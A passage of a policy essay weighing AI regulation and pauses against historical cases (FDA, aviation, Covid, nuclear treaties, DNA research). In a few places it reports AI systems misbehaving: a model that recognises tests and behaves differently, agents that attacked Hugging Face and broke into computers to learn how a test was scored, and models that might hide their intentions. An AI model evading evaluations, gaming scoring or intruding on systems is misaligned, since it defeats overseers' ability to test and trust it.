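They therefore compared the United States with Britain, which introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall reflects everything except the American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1. Their more careful estimates put the law's effect at a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which is more than a third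 of the total rise in the cost of a new drug. The true effect could be larger, because British companies also had to meet American standards to sell in America.

So Peltzman was right that the law discouraged new drugs, but he probably exaggerated how much. It is harder to say whether the law did more harm than good. An economist who worked for a government review panel in the 1970s thought the available evidence could not settle the question.

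Some free-market writers are far more certain. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who say that the 1962 law caused more deaths than thalidomide did and would have done little or nothing to prevent the original tragedy. The second claim does not account for the American victims. Seidman reports that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide as an experimental drug, often without knowing it was experimental, and that ten babies were born with deformities as a result. The 1962 law tightened the rules for that kind of testing.

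The FDA also corrected some mistakes without a repeal. It approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one official with the power to block them distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs. The Cato Institute complains that Britain gained several drugs for high blood pressure in this period while the United States gained none, but it credits new managers at the FDA with clearing the backlog.

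### One standard for every disease

A drug trial can err by passing a useless drug or by failing a good one. By convention, a useless drug may have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines what limit would minimise the total harm to patients from both errors for 25 deadly diseases.

For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual one. Patients who will otherwise die soon lose little by trying a drug that fails, but they lose a great deal if the FDA rejects a drug that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, so the usual standard is too lax. An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver. It also called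 criticism of regulators that ignores the severity of the disease "uninformed and vacuous".

The results depend on assumptions about how many drugs work and how bad their side effects are. They also describe only a statistical convention, and the FDA has faster procedures for serious illnesses. But they show how one rule can both over-regulate and under-regulate. An AI law that applied the same test to a model for reading X-rays and a model for designing viruses would have the same defect.

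### Whom do people blame?

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people and kill 100. An official who approves it gets all the blame for the 100 deaths. If the official rejects it, hardly anyone can tell which patients it would have saved, so assume the official gets only 5 percent of the blame for those 1,000 deaths. Approval then brings 100 units of blame and rejection brings 50, so a self-interested official rejects the drug, even though 900 more people die as a result. With these invented numbers, approval is safer for the official only if the drug saves more than 20 people for each one it kills.

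Seidman quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the approval of drugs, but that the agency could not find one about its failure to approve a drug. When Peltzman testified before a Senate subcommittee in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson kept demanding that he name one important drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman replied that his argument depended as much on drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name.

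The same bias produces too little regulation when nobody can identify the hazard's victims. Seidman's example is that people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on making mines safer. Similarly, no doctor can say which patients died because of smoke from a particular coal power station, but the station's owners and workers know what a stricter rule would cost them.

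AI could push officials to be too strict or too lenient. If a criminal uses a newly approved model to shut down a hospital, people will know which official approved it, but they won't miss a medical discovery that a rejected model would have led to. Users do notice at once when they lose a model they already have, as Anthropic's customers did when Fable 5 disappeared, so an official risks more criticism by recalling a model than by refusing to approve it. And an official gets little credit for preventing a worldwide catastrophe, for the reasons Tabarrok gave. Governments might therefore be too strict about moderate, visible harms and too lenient about the worst ones. That would be a serious failure, but leaving AI unregulated would fix only the excessive strictness and leave the worst harms unaddressed.

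### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Supporters of regulation often cite commercial flying as a success. MIT News reports that a study by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that flying commercially has become about twice as safe every decade since the late 1960s. (Arnold Barnett is a management professor, not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about pausing AI.) The study's worldwide figure was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, according to ScienceAlert, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*.

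In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration set a goal of cutting the fatality rate on American airlines by 80 percent by 2007. A passenger's risk of dying fell 95 percent, from 1 in 2.9 million flights in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15, according to slides by Arnold Barnett published by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019).

None of these figures shows how much of the improvement came from regulation. Engines became more reliable, and airlines had their own strong reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and make front-page news. Regulation did make some specific contributions. After an airliner and a small plane collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986, Congress made airlines install equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. Government investigators also publish the causes of crashes, so that every airline can learn from one company's accident.

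Comparing countries gives a little more evidence. From 2008 to 2015, the risk of death per boarding was about 1 in 20 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 1 million on airlines from the least developed countries, although airlines around the world buy many of the same aircraft. Better regulation may explain part of the difference, but so may better airports, newer planes and more training.

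American aviation also shows that a government can remove one kind of regulation and keep another. In 1978 Congress began to deregulate fares and routes, and it later abolished the board that Stigler had criticised for keeping out new airlines. It kept the safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. The restrictions on competition had lasted forty years, which supports the critics' claim that governments are slow to repeal mistakes, but safety did not depend on those restrictions.

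The Boeing 737 MAX is the main failure in this record. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading played a central part in both crashes, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did.

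A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the 737 MAX and that the FAA had failed in its oversight. This supports the critics' warnings about letting Boeing's employees certify the plane. It does not suggest that Boeing would have built a safer plane without a regulator, since it would still have been rushing to compete with Airbus.

The case also complicates the theory of unequal blame, which predicts that officials will be too strict about dangers as visible as plane crashes. Before the crashes, the danger was hidden in software, while a delay would have visibly hurt an important American company. Afterwards, the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. Even with both crashes included, the worldwide risk of dying on a flight was 42 percent lower in 2018–22 than in 2008–17.

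### Covid-19 tests and vaccines

The United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 in January 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, designed a test and began sending kits to state laboratories in early February. Many laboratories soon found that the kits gave unreliable results. The CDC's later review found that one component was contaminated and another had a design fault.

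Along with the faulty test, an FDA rule held back testing. Hospitals and universities could have made their own tests, but once the government had declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's authorisation to use them. The FDA did not relax this rule until 29 February. By then South Korea, which had found its first case at about the same time as the United States, had tested tens of thousands of people. The United States had tested a few thousand at most, and the virus had spread there largely undetected.

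The FDA then made the opposite mistake. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without its authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and the FDA tightened the rules again in May.

That same month the government launched Operation Warp Speed, which helped several companies develop vaccines by different methods. It paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so taxpayers would bear the loss if a vaccine failed. The companies still had to run large trials, and the FDA still had to review the results. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months after the programme began, whereas new vaccines had usually taken years.

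The programme doesn't deserve all the credit. Pfizer and BioNTech developed that first vaccine without the programme's research money, although the government had promised to buy 100 million doses for almost $2 billion. Scientists had also worked on the underlying methods for years. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths worldwide in their first year, but many of those vaccines came from companies and countries outside the programme.

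The two episodes differed mainly in how much depended on a single organisation. When the CDC's test failed, the law stopped others from providing a replacement. AstraZeneca's vaccine, which Warp Speed also funded, never received American authorisation, but this hardly mattered because other companies had succeeded. The incentives had also changed, because daily death counts made the harm of waiting for a vaccine obvious to everybody, whereas in February few Americans could see what they were losing without tests.

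Operation Warp Speed is weaker evidence for restricting AI than it may appear. It mostly gave companies money and guaranteed sales, and a government that can speed up an industry this way may still be bad at deciding when that industry should stop.

### How similar is frontier AI?

The table compares the cases on four features that affect how well regulation can work.

| Technology | How well people understand the hazard | Whether people can limit or undo the harm | What small accidents teach | Companies to oversee |
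| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Well, though the chance of an accident is uncertain | Contaminated land can stay unusable for decades | A little, because accidents are rare | A few reactor makers and dozens of utilities |
| Drugs | Poorly for a new drug, until trials | Companies can withdraw a drug, but not cure everyone it hurt | A lot, through trials on volunteers | Hundreds |
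| Airliners | Well | Regulators can ground a fleet after a crash | A lot, because investigators study every crash | Two main manufacturers and hundreds of airlines |
| Covid-19 tests and vaccines | Well within months | Laboratories can replace a bad test, but not recover lost weeks | A lot, and quickly | Dozens |
| Frontier AI | Only partly, and new models bring new hazards | A company can switch off its own service, but nobody can recall a published model | Something, but the worst accident may not resemble the small ones | A handful |

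Drug approval is the closest match for the danger of people misusing a model, since officials could test a model before its release. This approach would also carry over the losses Peltzman described. But a model like Astra can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently, which a drug cannot do. A harmful model can also hurt people who never used it, whereas harmful drugs mainly hurt the people who take them.

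The 1962 law offers another parallel. The ten American thalidomide babies were harmed during the testing of a drug, and Hugging Face was harmed during the testing of AI, when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A rule that required checks only before a model's public release would not have covered that attack, so any AI rule modelled on drug approval would also have to cover tests inside the company.

The lessons of aviation apply best to AI accidents that are small, frequent and easy to investigate. Cochrane recommends learning from accidents, but this requires investigators with a right to see the evidence, and no AI law yet grants that right in the way aviation law does. Learning also takes time. Flying took five decades to become 39 times safer, and people died in crashes throughout that period. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, there might be no opportunity to apply what was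 learned.

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in that few companies are involved and a disaster could have lasting effects. Changing the rules partway through a project would do less damage in AI, because a training run takes months and a reactor can take more than a decade to build. The danger that a rule pushes people to a worse substitute is more relevant. A strict rule could backfire, as the nuclear rules may have done, if it drove users from a careful company's model to a reckless company's equally capable one, but not if they went back to last year's models. Coal kills more people than nuclear power partly because even the worst reactor accident is limited, so someone who thinks frontier AI could kill everybody cannot assume that the alternative is just as bad.

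Because there are so few frontier AI developers, regulators could know each one well, as the FAA knew Boeing. But they might also hesitate to damage a company whose success matters to the country.

### How to reach either conclusion

Critics and supporters of regulation can both make their case by selecting real examples. A critic could cite American reactors, the missing heart drugs and the CDC's test kits as evidence that governments kill people by getting in the way, while a supporter could cite thalidomide, airline safety and the Covid vaccines as evidence that governments save lives.

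Suppose there were only ten relevant cases in history, and regulation had helped in five and done harm in five. A writer arguing either side could choose three supporting examples in ten different ways without saying anything false, although the full record favours neither side.

The choice of dates and places also affects how regulation looks. The FDA looks prudent in 1961 and obstructive in 1970. Nuclear regulation looks ruinous in the United States, but much less so in Japan. A history of the FAA that stops in 2015 leaves out the 737 MAX crashes, and one that begins with the first crash leaves out most of the improvement in safety.

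More cases would not necessarily help. Supporters of regulation could add leaded petrol, since the amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, as the government phased out the fuel. Critics could add other rules that protected companies from competition, such as the old controls on airline routes. Opioids would count against the FDA, which approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995, but the fault there was too little regulation. Past moratoria and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty would be relevant to stopping a technology altogether.

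A fairer method is to decide which features matter before looking at the results, and then include every case that has them. Someone worried about cyberattacks might choose technologies that cause frequent, limited accidents, which would include aviation. Someone worried about extinction would need technologies whose first serious accident could kill everyone, and no regulator has a track record of regulating such a technology.

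## Would a pause leak, become permanent or need dangerous powers?

Critics predict that developers would carry on abroad or in secret during a pause, that the pause would become a permanent ban, or that governments could enforce it only with dangerous powers.

How serious each failure would be depends on whether the pause is national or international. Either kind can be conditional, meaning it begins only after a stated event, such as a model failing a safety test, or ends once developers meet a stated requirement.

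### Would development move elsewhere?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose says that an ideal pause would bind every country able to build powerful AI. She thinks that very unlikely, because each country would gain so much by staying out or cheating, so she considers what would happen if only some Western countries paused. Illegal labs in those countries would train models remotely on foreign computers. Researchers who care least about safety would go to work for foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Foreign governments would fund faster development while they had the chance. Less careful people would therefore do most of the work that continued.

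How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the pausing country is. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and the Chinese companies keep up their present speed. A six-month American pause would cut the lead to three months, and a two-year pause would leave the Americans 15 months behind.

The Chinese companies might speed up if American researchers joined them, but they might also slow down, because followers learn partly by copying. A pause would also leave fewer new models to steal, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing trained models from American companies.

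Belrose also expects a pause to make AI more dangerous once it ends. Chip makers would keep improving their chips while developers waited. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all this extra computing power, known as an overhang, as soon as the pause ended, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to notice and correct its faults. This is a strong objection to a long pause but a weak one to a short pause, because one year at that rate adds only about 32 percent, although companies might also build many more data centres in that time.

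Her remaining objection is that a pause in 2023 would have left safety researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align fairly well. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced theories that mostly did not hold up. This objection is less persuasive now. If a pause began today, researchers could study Astra, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence that alignment was not going as well as she thought.

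A reader of her essay complained that it attacked a straw man, because supporters want a partial pause only as a stopgap until there are stronger international rules. The reply was that a stopgap and a partial pause seemed to be the same thing. They differ if the pausing country is willing to restart when others refuse to join. By setting a deadline, it risks only part of its lead instead of all of it.

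### Nine countries with nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the treaty people most often propose as a model for AI. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* treats it as a warning. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American power with most of the treaty's limited success, because allies stopped short of building a bomb when they believed the United States would defend them. Now that allies are less sure of this, politicians in Japan are openly discussing nuclear weapons, and most South Koreans want their country to have them.

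The same record looks much better compared with what people expected at the time. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty.

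Kennedy may have been too gloomy, and nobody can separate the treaty's effect from that of American promises. But those promises were also government policy. Governments somehow kept dozens of countries that could have built the bomb from doing so, which is hard to reconcile with the view that restraint always leaks.

An AI treaty that worked as well as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might still not be good enough. The world has so far survived nine nuclear powers, but if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, a single leak could be fatal. An AI treaty would then only delay the danger, and the nuclear record suggests that the length of the delay would vary. India tested a nuclear device four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, while North Korea took 36 years.

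### Can anyone train a frontier model in secret?

Frontier training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, so it is easier to find than most software work. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a proposal that relies on this. Some of them explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. To train a model well beyond Astra, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were being used for something else.

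The researchers want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run an approved model but can't practically train a new one. Existing training chips would gradually go out of use. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, suggest in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus) that such a pause might last about ten years.

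The proposal's weak point is that training keeps getting more efficient. Matthew Barnett cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved about every nine months. Suppose a forbidden model needs 200,000 chips today and frontier training improves at the same rate. It would need about 31,000 chips after two years, 2,000 after five and 20 after ten. Inspectors can look for 31,000 chips working together, but not for 20. The estimate is very uncertain, and progress would slow if researchers couldn't try out their ideas on large machines. According to the proposal, the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

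In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that tackles this problem directly. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these terms:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a tenth of the amount at which the European Union presumes serious risks.
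- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations may go ahead only under monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, must be in a place that inspectors can monitor.
- Members track chips and check what their owners use them for.
- Members also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect.

The arithmetic supports a limit of 16 chips, even though that sounds very low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 percent of that speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A lone owner below the limit therefore can't do much. Owners who secretly linked their machines could do more. So could anyone who found a more efficient method, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

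The drafters think their terms would be enough if countries adopted them now, but concede that advances in AI could weaken the treaty and that the political will is missing. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, are more pessimistic. They interviewed arms-control negotiators and concluded that a treaty won't happen as things stand. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they say that the Senate would have to ratify it and that the United States cannot yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. They expect Trump and Xi to make a deal only after an AI disaster has killed people, so they want the means to enforce it ready by then.

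Inspectors would have an easier job during a shorter pause, because a cheat would have much less time to benefit from better methods. Daniel Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A* that the United States and China stop frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, because world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. That is a fair criticism of the politics, but the technical problem is smaller than it would be for a ten-year pause.

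### Would a pause ever end?

Barnett thinks that once a pause started, governments would tend to extend it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

His main reason is that nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The system might be hiding its intentions even from people who examine it closely. If a government requires such a proof before training can resume, Barnett doubts that developers will have one within six months, and thinks they might not have one for decades. The overhang would make officials more nervous each year about ending the pause. Other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs, might also take over the campaign.

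His example is Germany, where Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami hit the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Her government shut the country's seven oldest reactors, and none reopened. That summer parliament voted to close every German reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three stopped in April 2023.

The case supports Barnett, but Germany had planned to end nuclear power long before the moratorium. Public opposition was decades old, and the country had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel's government gave the reactors extra years only in the autumn of 2010. The moratorium suspended that extension, and the accident led Germany back to the policy it had recently abandoned.

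Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote in 2026 that the world has never seen a committee with the power to hold back a big change until it judged the change good, and then allow it. He says such bodies have typically just blocked change indefinitely.

The best test is a pause in biology. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would have given them genes from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The halt was voluntary. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, though the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of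 Health, which funds much American medical research, issued rules for the scientists it funded in June 1976 and began to relax them in 1978, as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

Politicians managed something similar in the same years. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for three months in July 1976. It extended the halt once, then let the work go ahead in February 1977 under conditions that a panel of local citizens had recommended.

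The American government's pause on gain-of-function research also ended. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier, or help them spread through the air between mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH made exceptions for ten. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a system for reviewing such experiments before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding while officials wrote a stricter policy.

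Hanson's claim is therefore wrong if taken literally. Regulators of medicines and aircraft are further exceptions, since they block new products every year and later approve many of them. He could reply that one drug or one type of experiment is not a big change, and both biological pauses did leave most biology alone. The later one covered only federal funding. The scientists who called for restraint in 1974 also wanted to do the experiments, so they had a strong reason to find a way to do them safely.

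Some halts do last. Barnett lists human cloning, genetic changes that a person's children would inherit, and nuclear tests above ground. But the original moratorium on nuclear tests failed by leaking. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without agreeing on inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and within two months it had set off the largest bomb in history. The 1963 treaty lasted because it banned only the tests that other countries could detect from a distance and left underground tests legal.

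AI resembles both groups. Rich companies and their investors would press hard for a restart, which few people did for cloning. But the public might resist them, as it did in Germany. Wiblin reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. Barnett's range of 10 to 50 percent is wide, but a few precedents this different from one another can't narrow it much.

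### The fear that AI would never recover

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that a pause could become permanent even if governments lifted it on time. The writer attributes AI progress to the slow improvement of chips and the recent flood of investment, which depends on momentum and confidence. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave, only the improvement of chips would remain, and the result would probably be an "AI winter", a period of little funding and interest. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies".

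A winter would not end AI, which recovered from earlier ones in the 1970s and the late 1980s, though investors do panic and a data centre without customers soon becomes a burden. Training would also keep getting cheaper as chips improved. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years and $4 million in twenty, and at some point a university could afford it. AI would fail to recover only if somebody kept forbidding it, so whether a pause became permanent would depend on politics.

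The essay is also hard to reconcile with Belrose's warning. She fears that AI would leap forward after a pause because unused computing power had built up, while wolajacy fears that it would hardly advance because nobody would pay for it. Either is possible, but a critic can't give both full weight. The leap is more likely after an international pause that lets companies keep buying chips for existing models, and the slump is more likely after one that makes investors doubt they will earn their money back.

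Katja Grace thinks people would very probably resume AI development after a pause. She finds it strange that anyone would accept huge sacrifices to keep that choice from later generations, and suspects that such people think today's society is much more capable of deciding for itself than any future society will be. Her reply is less convincing if a future government has strong reasons of its own to keep the ban.

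### Enforcement and tyranny

The longer a pause lasts, the more people a government has to watch. Barnett expects that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which is the limit in MIRI's draft. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. Ideas for better methods can come from small experiments and spread in ordinary research papers, so stopping them would mean policing what people normally consider free speech. He also compares a country that breaks a pause to a tax haven. Governments have repeatedly tried to get rid of tax havens, but a small country gains too much from being one, and it would gain far more from AI. He concludes that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he is not certain.

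Nick Bostrom once imagined that this might involve everybody wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, computers interpreting the recordings as they arrived, and officers watching anyone who seemed suspicious. Barnett adds that habits formed under such a regime could outlast it. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after their dictatorship ended.

Enforcing a pause could also lead to war. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A pause agreement will leak if nobody would enforce it against a determined cheat, but enforcing it by bombing could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

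Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, thinks the powers would spread even if nobody intended it. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. More and more countries and companies can therefore afford powerful AI, so a regulator would have to expand to keep up. He also sees no clear line between AI and other software, so an agency that began with a few data centres could end up supervising most computing. He thinks this would in effect require a world government, whereas existing global regulators can do little more than criticise.

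Nuclear inspectors are a partial answer to Hanson. They visit plants in many countries and report what they find, without governing any of them. Governments then decide whether to impose sanctions. This works mainly because a country needs rare materials and large facilities to build a bomb. A pause on AI could work the same way while frontier training also needs large facilities, which may be the case for several years. After that, Hanson and Barnett's argument is stronger, unless a ban on research and better chips keeps training expensive. Such a ban would cover thousands of specialists instead of everybody with a computer, but it would still restrict what they may study and publish.

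Even the full police state has to be compared with what unrestricted AI might bring, which Wei Dai thinks includes a greater danger of totalitarian government. One reason to agree is that dictators have needed many people to control a population, and AI removes that limit. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and used more than 170,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. With AI, a tiny staff can monitor everyone's messages, and AI could one day run an army that never refuses an order. Today's models may already be good enough for the surveillance, so a pause would not remove that danger, but it could keep governments from acquiring such an army.

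*Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, an essay posted on a rationalist forum, adds that delaying controls can make enforcement harsher. If advanced AI makes terrible weapons cheap and training costs keep falling, then the more widely the technology spreads at first, the more intrusive any later control must be. Barnett shows that a long pause would need frightening powers, but a government that did nothing for ten years and then faced a real emergency might hurriedly adopt the same powers.

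Barnett would accept a police state if a global AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, because he thinks the catastrophe would be worse. In 2023 he found the arguments that one was coming too abstract, and noted that GPT-4 understood human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Since then, agents have broken into other companies' computers. This is the kind of evidence about real systems that he said was missing, although the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored, which is a much smaller aim than taking over the world.

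### The case for brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) while granting most of what the critics predict. He admits that better algorithms make any computing that escapes a pause more powerful. He worries most that an international pause would concentrate power or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian countries. A badly run pause could also cause a backlash without making anyone safer.

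He still thinks that societies should build the ability to stop. He argues that accepting that there are realistic cases in which humanity survives only by slowing down, yet opposing a slowdown in every case, amounts to saying "then our plan is to die". This argument supports giving governments a working way to stop if the evidence gets worse, but it doesn't show that a pause is wise now.

Carlsmith also describes a conflict between two of the critics' fears, that a pause would become permanent and that it would lead to tyranny. Simply halting progress, which he calls "red-lighting", needs relatively little machinery. Deciding when developers may take the next step, which he calls "green-lighting", needs an institution that can test advanced systems from several countries, and those countries might have to share their most valuable algorithms with it. So the more carefully governments plan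 for a pause to end, the more power they may have to give to one institution. Without that institution, a pause is less likely to lead to tyranny but more likely to become permanent.

Grace wants governments to pause frontier AI development as soon as they can. Many of her acquaintances would prefer to wait until the last safe moment, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. She answers that nobody can stop exactly when it becomes necessary, because a pause takes time to organise, AI would keep improving in the meantime, and nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are. She also rejects the argument that governments should save a pause for later because the public will tolerate only so many months of it. She thinks one pause would make the next much easier, because the machinery would already exist and people would have seen that it can be done.

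Readers of her argument raised Covid-19 as a counterexample. Governments learned a great deal from the pandemic, but it left many citizens less willing to accept restrictions such as lockdowns again. But a halt to frontier training, unlike lockdowns, would disrupt hardly anyone's life. An early pause could still discredit the idea of pausing if China caught up during it and the pause didn't seem to have prevented any harm.

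Both sides can cite the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who wants AI stopped, welcomed it in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*. He says that the government acted "like a clown show" and for bad motives, but that nobody can now claim it is unable to act. Prakash Narayanan, a host of the programme Shapira was speaking on, called the order "a small tyranny" because the government seemed selective and almost vengeful. The order shows that Washington can take a model away from the public in three days. It shows much less about a pause, since Anthropic could go on training new models the whole time.

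### Which pause is open to which failure?

The table sets out where each kind of pause is weakest.

| Kind of pause | Leakage | Permanence | Dangerous powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National | High once the pause outlasts the country's lead | Low, because foreign progress creates pressure to restart | Moderate: inspectors in domestic data centres |
| International | Low at first, then higher as training gets cheaper | Higher, because no outside rival forces a restart | High if the pause lasts many years |
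| Conditional | Depends on which countries take part | Low if developers can meet the condition, very high if they cannot | Depends on who judges whether they have met it |

A national pause is the easiest to organise in principle, but the United States is unlikely to pass one soon. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a ban on building new AI computing capacity in the country. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections, but overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

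One commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a summary of Cochrane's views, agreed that government rules on AI probably wouldn't work well, but favoured an international pause because it would need less competence on technical details. That is true of the rule itself, since an official can check a limit on computing without understanding how a model works. But verifying that a rival power obeys the limit is a technical task at least as hard as testing a model.

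A conditional pause is meant to avoid the worst of both, and one version depends on what other developers do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a single leading company stop its frontier training, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would then lose only some months of its lead to leakage. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really joining in, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. A government could make the same offer to another government and would have the same difficulty.

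In the other version, developers continue until a model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as copying itself to new computers without help, and then stop until they can show that they have the risk under control. Supporters say this gives safety researchers stronger models to work with. They also say many people who reject a general pause would accept this one, since few would insist on building something that had just failed a test for extreme danger.

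The pause may be triggered too late, though, because a model that recognises a test, as Astra sometimes did, could hide the ability that should trigger it. The condition for restarting is also hard to set. If developers must prove that a model is safe, the result is Barnett's permanent ban, even though nobody voted for it. If they only have to show that they have tried hard, the pause will end whenever a company says so. A workable standard lies between the two, perhaps a maximum level of risk that independent testers are willing to accept, but whoever chose those testers would hold much of the power that Barnett and Hanson fear.

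## Can rules be designed to do less harm when government fails?

Several proposals for AI rules try to limit the damage from mistakes they assume governments will make. The proposals address four weaknesses: officials know too little, companies influence them, bad rules tend to stay in force, and governments may abuse their power. None deals with all four, and some reduce one weakness by making another worse.

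### Learn now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules on AI for now, but to spend heavily on the ability to write good ones. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps as many options open as possible. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though nobody knows what it will be able to do. Building a competent agency takes years, so a government that hires nobody until the danger is obvious will have to improvise.

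Their plan has roughly these steps:

1. Developers publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information, such as test results, to a federal office.
2. Auditors check whether those policies are good enough and whether the developers follow them.
3. The law protects employees who tell the government about a serious danger, even if their company has done nothing illegal.
4. The government hires more AI experts than it needs at present, and tests new models.
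5. If the evidence shows an intolerable risk, the government regulates, using the staff and information it already has.

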